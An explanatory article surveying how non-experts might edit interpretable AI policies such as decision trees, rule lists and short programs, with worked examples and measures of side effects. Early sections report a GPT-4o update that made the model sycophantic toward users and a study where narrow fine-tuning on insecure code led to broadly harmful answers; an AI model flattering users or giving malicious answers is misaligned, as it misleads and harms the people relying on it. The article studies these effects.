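# Can Non-Experts Safely Correct an AI by Editing Its Interpretable Policy?

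## What does it mean to edit an AI's policy, and when is an edit safe?

An AI system that acts, such as one that steers a robot or plays a game, follows a policy that maps each situation it observes to an action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) formally defines each situation as a "state", a list of observed features, and the policy as a function that assigns every state either one action or a probability for each possible action. In most current systems, a neural network stores the policy as many numbers that nobody can read as instructions. A person can read and follow an interpretable policy and so, at least in principle, change it.

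Three such forms matter most here. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action or a prediction, known as a leaf. A cleaning robot could run on this one:

```
Battery low?   yes: dock.     no: go to the next test.
Floor dirty?   yes: vacuum.   no: move on.
```

A rule list consists of if-then rules that the system reads from the top, and the first rule that applies decides. A default at the bottom covers whatever is left. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) prints one that sorts people by income, and in plain words it begins:

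```
if capital gain is at least 5,119, predict high
else if marital status is single, predict low
```

The rule that applies is also the reason for the prediction, which *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) presents as the format's advantage. The order of the rules matters. A single person with a large capital gain gets "high" because the second rule applies only to cases that the first rule doesn't match.

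A programmatic policy is a program, usually in a small language made for the task, though ordinary Python will do:

```
if diver_0.x > 0:
    return "UP"
```

These two lines come from *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024), which turned policies for Atari video games into short programs. The lines send a submarine up to bring a diver to the surface.

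A readable model is sometimes only a proxy that imitates the model that makes the decisions. Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that build a readable proxy for an opaque one. Editing a proxy doesn't change the AI's behavior until someone puts the proxy in control or transfers the change to the original model.

### Editing and training

Editing a policy directly means changing its tests, their order or its leaves by hand. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) describes a typical interface. Users see their AI teammate's decision tree on a screen and can add or remove tests, choose which features the tests use, and change the actions at the leaves and their probabilities. The tree can be up to four tests deep, with at most 16 leaves.

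People more commonly correct an AI system by training it on evidence, such as labels (the right answers for some examples), demonstrations (the user does the task while the system records it) or ratings (the user marks outputs as good or bad). With all of these, the user indicates what should have happened in particular cases, and the training algorithm determines how widely the correction applies to other cases.

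*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of how editing a policy differs from training it with examples. Alice wants her email program to file messages from her colleague Bob under "sports" when they mention hockey. If she drags one such message into the folder, the program may learn to associate the folder with hockey or with Bob. If she can edit the list of words the program relies on, she can avoid this ambiguity by adding "hockey" herself.

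Kulesza and colleagues also measured the trade-off, with 77 people who had taken at most an introductory programming course. Each had half an hour to teach a program to tell hockey messages from baseball messages. Those who could edit the word list averaged 0.85 on an accuracy score where 1 is perfect, while those who could only label messages averaged 0.77. The editing group also labelled only about a quarter as many messages. But when the researchers later trained classifiers on the labels alone and let them use every word in the labelled messages, the label-only group's larger set of examples gave a score of 0.94. When examples are plentiful and easy to get, labels can therefore beat hand edits on overall accuracy, and the user never has to put the rule into words.

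The user gives up control over what else changes. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT, and among other changes it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and anger, although no individual user had asked for this by rating a response. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes together had probably weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

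A controlled experiment found a wider spread. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the new model gave malicious or otherwise harmful answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Similar behaviour did not appear when the training examples showed users explicitly asking for insecure code, so the spread depended on the framing of the examples as well as the code itself. The experiment instilled a fault, and an ordinary correction may well spread less, but nobody could have predicted this result by reading the training data.

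*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) gives this risk and the expense of retraining as reasons to prefer targeted changes. It concedes that such changes are not yet fully practical for neural networks. A person can make a targeted change to a tree or a short program by typing it in.

### Counting what an edit does

A user who edits a policy has some target cases in mind, the situations in which the behaviour should change. Two measures then describe the result:

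- **Fix rate** = target cases that the policy now handles as wanted ÷ all target cases
- **Side-effect share** = changed cases outside the target ÷ all changed cases

The fix rate and the side-effect share are of little use alone. An edit that corrects one of sixty target cases and changes nothing else has a side-effect share of zero, even though it leaves fifty-nine cases uncorrected. If the complaint was that a robot makes too much noise, an edit that makes it stand still permanently has a perfect fix rate, but the robot can no longer do any task that requires it to move.

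Researchers who edit single facts inside language models use measures similar to both. *SCAN* (2026) tests "reliability", whether the model gives the new answer when asked, and "locality", whether its answers to out-of-scope questions stay the same. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) defines similar quantities as averages over a test set and adds "generality", whether the model still gives the new answer when the question is rephrased. The fix rate already includes a test of generality because it is measured over all the target cases, not only the incident that prompted the edit.

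The side-effect share compares the edited model's behaviour with its old behaviour, whether the old behaviour was right or wrong. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes how common tests instead compare the edited model's answers with correct answers written by people. These tests can miss a switch from one wrong answer to another.

A constructed example, with invented numbers, shows how the measures work. Suppose the cleaning robot above has logged 1,000 states. In 100 the battery is low and it docks. In 400 of the others the floor is dirty and it vacuums, and in the remaining 500 it moves on. Its owner wants no vacuuming while the baby sleeps. The baby is asleep in 60 of the 400 vacuuming states, and those 60 are the target cases. The owner might try any of three edits:

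- Edit A changes the "vacuum" leaf to "move on".
- Edit B adds a test, "baby asleep?", below "floor dirty?". If the answer is yes the robot moves on, and otherwise it vacuums.
- Edit C puts the same test at the top of the tree, ahead of the battery check.

| Edit | Fix rate | States changed | Side effects | Side-effect share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 400 | 340 | 85% |
| B | 100% | 60 | 0 | 0% |
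| C | 100% | 75 | 15 | 20% |

An owner who only checks that the house is quiet at nap time will find the three edits equally good. But under Edit A, the robot never vacuums at all. Edit C uses the same words as Edit B but puts them in a different place, where the test also matches 15 states in which the baby is asleep and the battery is low. The robot used to dock in those states, and now it moves on.

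Most owners would consider Edit C worse than Edit A, even though Edit A is far worse by count. A floor that never gets clean is a nuisance that somebody notices within a day or two, whereas a robot that skips its charger can run out of power in the middle of a room. A count of single states also misses effects that build up over time, as this one does. Severity, meaning how much harm each changed case does, is therefore separate from both measures, and someone who knows what the system is for has to judge it.

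A medical case shows how an average can hide this. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) describe an editor for a type of model that adds up a separate score for each attribute of a patient, so a person can redraw the curve for age without changing the others. One model predicted that the risk of dying from pneumonia drops sharply after the age of 100. With a physician advising, the team raised the curve so that the oldest patients counted as no safer than slightly younger ones. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004, but the edit produced two new errors among the 28 patients it affected, who were disproportionately female.

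Both errors were false alarms, and whether that is acceptable depends on the disease. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the physicians who worked with Wang and colleagues preferred false alarms to missed cases. But in prostate cancer screening, according to the paper, false alarms are the greater danger.

The choice of denominator can also hide a problem. In the robot's log, Edit C leaves 925 of the 940 non-target states unchanged, so its locality is 98.4%, while its side-effect share is 20%. Both figures are correct, but the side-effect share makes the problem harder to dismiss.

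All these numbers also depend on which situations were logged. If no logged nap had coincided with a low battery, Edit C would have scored as well as Edit B. Edit B is only possible if the robot can tell that the baby is asleep. Kohler and colleagues point out the same limit in the submarine game, where no rule can refer to the oxygen level if the state leaves it out. An edit is therefore safe when it fixes the target cases and does no serious harm outside them, both in the recorded situations and in those the system will meet in use.

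### Who counts as a non-expert

"Non-expert" here means a person without training in machine learning, which covers people with very different strengths.

Some non-experts cannot program. They may know exactly what they want from a household robot but not realise that a rule's position in a list changes its effect. Others program for a living but have never worked with learned models. They can read the notation easily, but may be surprised that a learned policy can contain tests that no programmer would have written and that work only by coincidence. A third group consists of professionals who know the domain, such as physicians, loan officers or teachers. They are the best judges of severity but may struggle to express a judgement as a number. In a preliminary study reported in *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026), participants often asked for help choosing cut-off values.

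The groups overlap. *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering*, by Ko, Abraham and colleagues, reports that most programs are written by people whose expertise is not in programming, such as a teacher who builds a grading spreadsheet. A result for one group may not apply to another. Physicians who edit a risk curve with machine-learning researchers on the call are in a much better position than a parent alone with a robot.

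Orgad and colleagues, writing about neural networks, assign changes in a model's behaviour mainly to developers and researchers with access to its internals. They have domain experts validate the model's reasoning and end users decide whether to trust or override its output, perhaps with some controls for steering it. Letting non-experts edit the policy itself gives them a much larger role.

### The case for editing, and the worry

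The case for editing a policy is that edits are fast, exact and open to inspection. The original diver program had learned from a game score that rewards killing enemies but not rescuing divers, and it saved at least one diver in 18.6% of cases. Adding the two-line diver rule at the top raised this to 98.5%. In the tennis-like game Pong, Kohler and colleagues found that their program partly tracked the opponent's paddle, whose height matches the ball's almost perfectly in normal play. They replaced the opponent's position in the program with the ball's. The program played as well as before, and it no longer faltered in a version of the game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Neither repair needed retraining, and anyone who reads the program can see what changed.

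Chen and colleagues also argue that correcting examples one at a time makes it hard to spot a pattern of errors, whereas a rule governs every case it covers.

That reach is also worrying, because the editor may not foresee which cases a rule covers. The diver rule comes before every other test in its program, as Edit C does in the robot's tree, and the rescue rate does not measure what the rule displaced. Machine-learning researchers wrote both the diver rule and the Pong repair. A data scientist who tried the medical team's editor was uneasy even about colleagues: "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want."

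Kulesza and colleagues warn that users' corrections can make a system's predictions worse, so they gave their program an unlimited undo button. Wang and colleagues also provide undo, along with a history of every edit and running feedback on its effects, but they acknowledge that these features don't guarantee against harmful changes. Undo only helps someone who has noticed the damage. The house is quiet, so the owner who chose Edit C has no reason to look for a problem until the battery runs low during a nap.

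## How is a policy put into a form people can edit?

Most AI systems that learn to act use reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts its policy to earn more. This suits a neural network because a small change to its numbers makes a small change in behaviour, so the training algorithm can calculate which way to adjust them. Yes-or-no tests don't change smoothly, because a slightly different cut-off usually makes no difference and occasionally makes a large one. *SPOT* (2025), which trains tree policies, notes that finding the best tree is in general NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly for every problem.

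Researchers have found several ways to produce a policy that people can edit. They copy a trained neural network into a decision tree, soften a tree's yes-or-no tests while it trains, search through possible programs or, most recently, have a language model write the program.

### Copying a network into a tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network:

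1. The network plays the game, and software records each state along with the action the network takes there.
2. The software draws a training set from this record, picking states more often if a mistake there would be expensive. A standard algorithm then grows a tree that predicts the network's action from the state.
3. The tree plays. For every state it reaches, the software looks up what the network would have done and adds that to the record.
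4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the software keeps the tree that did best in testing.

The tree has to play because it makes mistakes that the network doesn't, and these can lead it to states the network never visited. Without step 3, the tree would have no examples of how to recover.

The weighting in step 2 uses two estimates of future reward. V(s) is the total reward to expect if the network acts from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the total if action a comes first and the network takes over afterwards. The chance of drawing a state is proportional to its weight:

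```
weight(s) = V(s) − the lowest Q(s, a) of any action a
```

As an invented example, suppose the cleaning robot is in a slightly dusty hallway, where the best action is worth 10 points and the worst is worth 9.8, so the weight is 0.2. When the battery is nearly empty, docking is worth 10 and the worst action is worth 1, so the weight is 9. The low-battery state is then 45 times as likely to enter the training set, and the tree will probably get it right even if it makes mistakes in hallways. For networks that output only action probabilities, with no estimate of Q, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability in place of Q.

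Counting how often a policy agrees with the network would not be enough to judge how well it performs. Bastani and colleagues construct a small maze in which one policy agrees with the ideal policy in every state but one and receives no reward, while another disagrees almost everywhere and receives nearly the full reward.

The weighting also makes trees smaller. In Pong, VIPER matched the network's perfect score with a tree of 769 nodes, counting both tests and leaves. The older method it builds on, which treats all states alike, needed 7,967. A single test with two leaves was enough to balance a pole on a moving cart. But the tree for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, had 9,757 nodes, too many for anyone to keep in mind while deciding what to change. Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees that software could check, which is a less demanding standard than readability. *Optimal Decision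 Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) later found that VIPER's trees were not the best available for their size.

One remedy is to cut the tree down afterwards. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, count how often a policy uses each node in test runs and remove the least-used ones. They keep a cut only if the average reward stays above a limit. In a simulated Moon landing, a tree with 1,024 leaves scored 237, a version with 116 leaves scored 138, and one with 32 leaves scored 206. Scores varied so much between landings that the 32-leaf tree may have beaten the 116-leaf tree by chance.

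Ringer and Tokic check the reward because some rarely used nodes are crucial. The check only protects against emergencies that occur in the test runs. If the battery never ran low during testing, the cleaning robot could lose its docking rule without any drop in the measured reward.

### Training the tree itself

A tree can also learn directly from rewards instead of copying a network. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, by Paleja, Munje and colleagues, describes one such tree, called an Interpretable Discrete Control Tree. It controls one of two cooks in Overcooked-AI, a game about making and delivering soup. People later edited this tree in the team's user study.

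During training, each test starts out soft. It computes

```
y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w·x − b)))
```

Here x is the list of features that describe the kitchen, w holds a weight for each feature, b is a threshold and α sets how sharply the result switches. The result y lies between 0 and 1 and changes smoothly with the weights, so the training algorithm can improve them step by step. But a cook's human partner could not read a weighted sum of every feature.

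The method therefore converts each soft test to a hard one. It keeps a single feature from the sum and rounds the result to yes or no, which leaves a question such as "is the soup ready?". The AI uses the hard test to pick a branch when it plays. When the algorithm calculates how to adjust the weights, it treats the test as if it were still soft.

Each leaf holds a probability for every action, and the AI picks its next action at random according to those probabilities. For example, a leaf might have the AI fetch an onion nine times in ten and a dish otherwise. A penalty during training discourages leaves that spread their probability over many actions. Paleja and colleagues note that leaves with one fixed action would be easier to understand, but trees built that way didn't learn to play as well.

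They trained trees of 8 to 256 leaves and found that the larger ones scored higher. They suggest that a big tree contains many smaller trees, which makes it more likely that one of them will train well. After training, a program prunes the tree from the top down, tracking which feature values are still possible at each point. If an earlier test has shown that the soup is ready, a second test of the same fact has only one possible answer, so the program deletes the branch that the AI can never reach. This cut the 256-leaf trees to two leaves in one kitchen and three in the other. Because the program removes only unreachable branches, the policy behaves exactly as before, which Ringer and Tokic's usage-based cuts can't guarantee.

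The AI's entire policy in the first kitchen is therefore one yes-or-no question with a set of probabilities on either side.

More recent work trains trees with hard tests from the start. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) optimises trees with one feature per test within standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, so people read the same tree that was trained.

### Learning a rule list

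Algorithms usually learn rule lists from labelled examples instead of rewards. For a policy, the labels can be actions that a network or a skilled person took. The simplest method finds one rule that labels many examples correctly, sets aside the examples that rule covers, and repeats this on the rest. This is fast, but a first rule that looks good on its own can leave examples that no short list of rules labels well.

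*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* compares whole lists instead. Its software starts from a stock of candidate conditions and looks for the list with the lowest value of

```
share of examples misclassified + λ × number of rules
```

λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must correct more than 1% of the examples to be worth adding.

There are far too many possible lists to try each one, but the software can discard most of them in groups. Suppose the best list so far has a value of 0.20, and the first two rules of another list misclassify 19% of all examples. Adding the penalty for two rules brings that list to 0.21, which is worse than 0.20. Later rules can't undo those mistakes because the first rule that applies decides, so the software discards every list that begins with the same two rules. Once it has examined or discarded every list,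 the best one it has found is provably the best that the candidate conditions allow.

The guarantee covers only how well the list matches the examples. Every mistake counts equally, so an optimal list could still get the low-battery cases wrong if they are rare.

### Searching for a program

A tree chooses each action from the current state alone. It has no way to express "repeat these four steps until you reach the top", which a program can do with a loop. Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, built a system called LEAPS that finds such programs using only rewards. Its test bed is Karel, a robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. The language is small enough to list in full:

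```
Actions:      move, turnLeft, turnRight, putMarker, pickMarker
Perceptions:  frontIsClear, leftIsClear, rightIsClear,
              markersPresent, noMarkersPresent
Control:      if, if-else, while, repeat n times, not
```

In a task called TopOff, Karel has to add a marker wherever one already lies. In slightly simplified notation, a program for this is:

```
while frontIsClear:
    if markersPresent:
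        putMarker
    move
```

LEAPS first learns to represent programs as lists of numbers, with the aim that programs that behave alike get similar lists. Trivedi and colleagues generated 50,000 random programs and used most of them to train two neural networks, one that turns a program into a list of numbers and another that turns the numbers back into a program. Training rewards the pair for recovering both the program's text and its behaviour, because programs with different text, such as `repeat 2 times: move` and `move move`, can have the same effect.

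For each new task, LEAPS then searches the map. It picks a batch of points, turns them into programs, runs the programs to see how much reward each earns, and picks the next batch near the points that did best. This repeats until the results settle or the search reaches its limit.

The programs did better than neural policies in some tasks and worse in others. In TopOff, LEAPS averaged 0.81 out of 1 and a neural network 0.32. In Harvester, where Karel has to collect a marker from every square, LEAPS scored 0.45 and the network 0.90. The programs did clearly better when the grid was enlarged. On a staircase and a maze of 100 by 100 squares, the programs that LEAPS had found on small grids still scored 1.00, while no neural policy scored above 0.04.

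Trivedi and colleagues blamed the Harvester result on their random training programs, most of which were shorter and simpler than the program this task needs. Later work supports them. In *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024) dropped the map and searched the programs directly. Their method starts with a random program and makes 250 variants, each by replacing a random piece with a randomly generated one. If a variant earns more reward, the search continues from there, and if none does, it starts again with a new program. This method scored 1.00 on all six of the original Karel tasks, including Harvester, which shows that the language could express a successful program and LEAPS had failed to find it.

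A language can also be too small to express the best strategy. *DiPRL* (2026) learns programs made only of if-else statements, and notes that they may be easy to read but suboptimal when the best strategy needs a loop.

### Programs written by language models

Random search is inefficient because most random programs are unlike anything a person would write. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search*, gave GPT-4 a description of each Karel task in English and used its programs as starting points. GPT-4 made fewer errors when it wrote Python first and then translated it into Karel's language. In one task, 99% of the translated programs were valid, compared with 30% of those written directly in Karel's language. Random variation then improved the programs until they solved all six original tasks. GPT-4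 couldn't make these improvements alone. In a hard two-room task, its own revisions stopped helping after about two rounds.

Newer models revise much better. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write Python programs for six Atari games and rewrite them after each game, using a record of play. With at most 20 attempts per run, the programs beat a neural network trained for 20 million steps in three of the six games. In Pong, one program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height, so the paddle kept arriving late. The model changed the target to where the ball would be five ticks later and cut the margin of error from 8 pixels to 4, and the score rose from −8 to +18.

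However, many of the model's edits were harmful. None of its programs crashed, but 72% of the games scored below the best program from earlier in the same run. In 28% of the games, the score fell by more than a quarter from the previous game. The system makes progress only because it stores the best version. Even with a full record of what went wrong, an editor can write code that runs without crashing and still often make a working policy worse.

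The strongest results so far come from *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-6 Astra read the source code of each simulated world, wrote a policy and refined it over trial runs. In 15 of 16 tasks, the policies beat neural networks trained by standard trial and error. Some of the rules are easy to put into words. In the battle game StarCraft, for example, a long-range fighter retreats when the nearest enemy close-combat fighter comes within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 if the long-range fighter has just fired. Across four StarCraft battles, the average win rate was 96% when the model had the source code and 92% when it didn't.

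### What readability costs

These comparisons show how far readable policies fall short of neural networks, or overtake them. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Readable policy | Neural network | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, tree of 769 nodes | 21 | 21 | Bastani and colleagues |
| Kitchen where the cooks must cooperate, tree | 315 | 403 | Paleja and colleagues |
| Kitchen where cooperation is optional, tree | 171 | 295 | Paleja and colleagues |
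| Karel, Harvester, program | 0.45 | 0.90 | Trivedi and colleagues |
| Pole on a cart, tree | 488 | 500 | Ringer and Tokic |
| HalfCheetah, tree of up to 1,024 leaves | 5,023 | 8,898 | Ringer and Tokic |
| StarCraft, hardest-hit network with any wins, program | 100% | 6% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Walking and running from recorded data, program | 59.9 | 80.6 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Robot hand from recorded data, program | 17.4 | 34.8 | Zhang and colleagues |

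The trees' much lower scores in the kitchens can't be attributed to readability alone, because Paleja and colleagues trained each tree with a single partner and the networks with a varied population of partners. They also wrote a simple cooperative strategy by hand for the second kitchen, and it scored 408, well above both the tree and the network. A readable policy could therefore play that kitchen very well, but the training method didn't find one.

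The Harvester result has a similar explanation. The network that scored 0.90 received the whole grid as input, while LEAPS used only Karel's five perceptions. A network limited to the same perceptions scored 0.32, lower than LEAPS's score.

As of 2026, the remaining gap is in fine physical control, such as running or handling objects with a robot hand. These tasks need smoothly varying motor commands, which a tree with one fixed command per leaf can only approximate in steps. Programs can calculate smooth commands, but they often become harder to read. For simulated walking robots, Ahmed and colleagues had a language model write readable quantities such as posture and the difference between the legs. A numerical search then fitted a table of weights that turns those quantities into motor commands. A person can read what the robot measures, but the table has no line to change if the robot's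 stride is too long.

One of Zhang and colleagues' HalfCheetah policies is a short program that computes each action from recorded examples of running, using a statistical formula called kernel regression. The code is readable, but it contains no rules about running that anyone could edit.

Some developers cap the size of a policy to keep it readable. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which learns programs for scheduling jobs, limits them to a depth of four because people struggle with larger ones, even though deeper programs could perform better.

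### When the readable version is only a copy

VIPER leaves the original network unchanged, so its tree is only a proxy until the developer puts it in control. The tree can also have faults that the network lacks. Bastani and colleagues made a 31-node tree from a network that played a simplified Pong. The tree played perfectly in 50 test games, but verification software found that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss when the ball started near the edge of the screen. The researchers fixed this by adding a test at the top of the tree. The network had never made that mistake. If the tree had been only a proxy, they would have fixed a problem that the real system didn't have and missed any faults particular to the network.

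A developer could transfer an edit to the network by retraining it to imitate the edited tree. But the network would then be learning from examples again, and the user would lose the exactness that made editing attractive. Alternatively, the developer could place the new rule in front of the network, so that the rule determines the action whenever it applies and the network handles all other cases. The rule is then part of the policy, although nobody can read the rest.

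Programs written by a language model partly avoid this problem, because they run without the model once they are written. But in a system like that of Ahmed and colleagues, the model rewrites the latest program after every game, so a person's edit would last only until one of those rewrites removed it.

### Features and actions chosen in advance

The kitchen tree can be so small because people had already simplified its inputs and actions. Its input is 13 yes-or-no facts, such as what each cook is holding and whether a pot is ready. Its actions are whole errands, such as fetching an onion, and a separate route-finding program works out the steps. A tree that received raw pixels and chose between left, right, up and down would need a vast number of tests, and a test like "is pixel 4,017 brighter than 0.3?" would mean nothing to a cook. The Atari programs likewise rely on other software to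 turn each image into a list of objects with positions and speeds.

A policy is also easier to edit when its features have clear names. In Zhang and colleagues' StarCraft policy, the test for an enemy close-combat fighter is written as `r[6] > .5`, and only a comment beside it explains what that means. A programmer could work with this, but most other people would depend entirely on the comment being right. Ringer and Tokic measure readability by a tree's number of leaves, but concede that a larger tree with clear features may be easier to understand than a smaller one with obscure features.

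A readable policy also depends on the exact form of its input. Zhang and colleagues' programs for four grid-world puzzles succeeded every time when their input was a window of seven by seven squares. With a window of five by five, success dropped to 1% or less. With the whole grid, success was between 0% and 11%, even though the input contained more information. After the language model revised the programs once, success returned to at least 98% in both cases.

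The choice of actions limits what an edit can change. A player can change when the AI cook fetches an onion, but not how it gets there. If the AI keeps blocking the doorway on its way to the onions, the player can't fix this by editing the tree, because nothing in the tree refers to doorways or routes. A developer would have to add them.

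## Why can a small edit change behaviour elsewhere?

One line of a readable policy usually determines what the AI does in many situations besides the one that prompted a complaint. How many depends on the policy's form and the line's position in it. The AI's actions also affect which situations it meets next, so an edit can lead it into ones it used to reach rarely or never, where it follows rules that nobody thought to check.

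### How far one line reaches

Suppose a training algorithm has produced this tree for the heating in a house:

```
Below 5°C outside?
  yes → Anyone home?   yes: heat to 21.    no: heat to 12.
  no  → Window open?   yes: heating off.   no: heat to 18.
```

One evening it is 8°C outside and the resident feels cold, so they raise the cold-weather threshold from 5°C to 10°C. The next time it is 8°C in the evening, the house heats to 21°C, as they wanted. But the cold-weather branch now handles all weather between 5°C and 10°C, and it doesn't check whether a window is open. The heating used to switch off when somebody aired a bedroom at 8°C, but now it runs. An empty house also cools to 12°C on those days instead of staying at 18°C.

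The branch for cold conditions has no window test because a tree-growing algorithm builds each branch from the examples that reach it. People rarely open windows in the cold, so very few examples would have supported such a test. An edit near the top of a tree therefore sends situations into a branch that the algorithm fitted to different situations. It also affects more situations than an edit lower down. In a full tree four tests deep, the top test affects all 16 leaves, while a test at the bottom affects two.

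Pruning can make this problem worse. Paleja and colleagues shrank their kitchen trees with a program that removed tests already answered by an earlier one, such as a second check on whether the soup is ready. If a user later removes the first check, the rest of the tree has no check on the soup, whereas the unpruned tree would still have one.

In a rule list, the danger lies in the order. Take a different, simpler heating policy:

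```
if a window is open, heating off
else if it is below 5°C outside, heat to 21
else heat to 18
```

This time the resident inserts a new rule, "if it is below 10°C outside, heat to 20", directly above the 5-degree rule. Any day colder than 5 degrees is also colder than 10, so the new rule always applies first and the 5-degree rule, though still visible, can never apply. The edit was meant to make the house warmer, but on the coldest days the house is now heated to 20 degrees instead of 21. If the resident had inserted the rule one line lower, it would have affected only the days between 5 and 10 degrees.

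The tenth rule in a list applies only when the first nine don't, so a reader has to keep all nine in mind to know what it does. If someone deletes a rule, the situations it handled fall through to a later rule, whose author may have assumed that an earlier rule would always handle them.

A program can run the same line many times. Karel, the grid robot, uses this program to walk along a row and add a marker wherever one already lies:

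```
while frontIsClear:
    if markersPresent:
        putMarker
    move
```

A user annoyed that Karel carries on to the far wall after the last marker might change the top line to `while markersPresent`. If the first three squares have markers and the others are bare, the edit works. If there is a gap in the markers, Karel stops at the gap and misses everything beyond it. If the first square is bare, Karel does nothing. If the markers run up to the wall, Karel gets stuck on the last square, where the condition is always true, and keeps adding markers until something stops the program. The user was thinking only about when the walk should end, but the old condition also kept Karel from getting stuck at the wall.

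Additive models, such as the one that predicted deaths from pneumonia, spread an edit more evenly. The model converts the total of a patient's scores into a risk:

```
score = base + f(age) + g(blood pressure) + …
risk  = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))
```

If someone raises the age curve by 1 for patients over 100, each of them gets 1 more point, whatever their other attributes. But the change in risk depends on the patient's original score. The risk rises from 50% to 73% for a patient whose score was 0, and from 1.8% to 4.7% for a patient whose score was −4. If the hospital's software raises an alarm at 50%, the edit produces new alarms only for patients whose scores were between −1 and 0. This helps explain how the physician's edit could affect 28 patients but produce only two new errors.

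The curves also depend on each other, because the algorithm fits them together. Suppose most patients over 100 live in nursing homes and the model already adds risk for that. The age curve may be low partly because it compensates for this, so raising it would count the same risk twice. The age curve also applies to everybody of a given age, so the editor cannot limit the change to, say, patients over 100 with low blood pressure, as an extra test in a tree would allow.

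### What happens after the edited step

So far, each edit has changed what the policy does in a given situation. An edit can also change which situations come up. In reinforcement learning, the performance difference lemma gives an exact formula for the resulting change in performance.

The lemma uses V and Q, the two quantities from VIPER, for the old policy: V_old(s) is the total reward to expect from state s, and Q_old(s, a) is that total if the AI takes action a first. A discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times its size. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than carrying on as before:

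```
adv(s, a) = Q_old(s, a) − V_old(s)
```

For a run that starts in state s₀, the lemma is then

```
V_new(s₀) − V_old(s₀) = E_new[ adv(s₀, a₀) + γ·adv(s₁, a₁) + γ²·adv(s₂, a₂) + … ]
```

where E_new is the average over the runs that the new policy produces. In words, the edit changes the total reward by the sum of the advantages of the new policy's actions, along the route that the new policy takes, with later steps discounted.

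In the proof, the first advantage, Q_old(s₀, a₀) − V_old(s₀), equals on average the first reward plus γ·V_old(s₁) minus V_old(s₀). The next term in the sum contains −γ·V_old(s₁), which cancels the γ·V_old(s₁) in the first, and the same happens at every later step. This leaves all the rewards along the new route, which add up to V_new(s₀), minus V_old(s₀).

The advantage is zero wherever the edited policy acts as the old one did, or zero on average if the policy picks its actions at random. The whole change in reward therefore comes from the states where the edit changed the action. The editor can't predict that change from reading the policy alone, because reading it doesn't show how good the new action is, counting everything that follows it, or how often the new policy reaches the edited states.

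An edit that increases the immediate reward can still make a policy worse. Suppose the discount is 0.9 and the old rule in state A earns 1 per step and stays in A. The value of A is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An edit replaces the rule's action with one that earns 2 but leads to state B, where an unedited rule earns 0 for ever. The value of A falls from 10 to 2.

The lemma gives the same answer. Q_old for the new action is 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2, so its advantage is 2 − 10 = −8. The new policy takes that action once. In B it acts as before, so the advantage there is zero and the total change is −8.

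Now suppose the editor tests the edit by replaying old logs. The old policy never left A, so the logs contain no visits to B. At every logged step the edited rule earns 2 where the old one earned 1, so the edit seems to double the value to 20. Even an editor who knew the true advantage of −8 would go wrong by using the log to count visits. Because every logged step is in A, the editor would predict a loss of 8 / (1 − 0.9) = 80, ten times the real one.

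Counting changed states doesn't help either. The edit changes the action only in A, the target case, so its fix rate is 100% and its side-effect share is 0%. The cleaning robot that skips its charger during a nap is a similar case, with a flat battery as state B.

Whether the same edit helps or hurts depends on the rule in B, which the edit doesn't change. If that rule earned nothing and led straight back to A, the AI would alternate between the two states, earning 2 every other step. The value V of state A would satisfy V = 2 + 0.81V, so V would be about 10.5, slightly higher than before the edit.

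The rule in B may be unreliable if the policy was learned, because training concentrates on the states that the policy visits. The parts of a tree that cover other states are therefore based on few or no examples. VIPER lets the tree play during training for this reason, but a person edits the tree after training, and the edit may lead to states that neither the network nor the tree ever visited.

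### Rules that residents write themselves

Home automation provides evidence from people who edit rules in daily life. Services such as IFTTT (short for "if this, then that") and Home Assistant let residents control their devices with trigger-action rules. Each rule has a trigger, an optional condition and an action, for example "IF the sensor detects motion, WHILE it is dark, THEN turn on the light". IFTTT users had created more than 19 million rules by 2015, according to *SAFECHAIN* (Hsu, Chiang and Hsiao, 2019).

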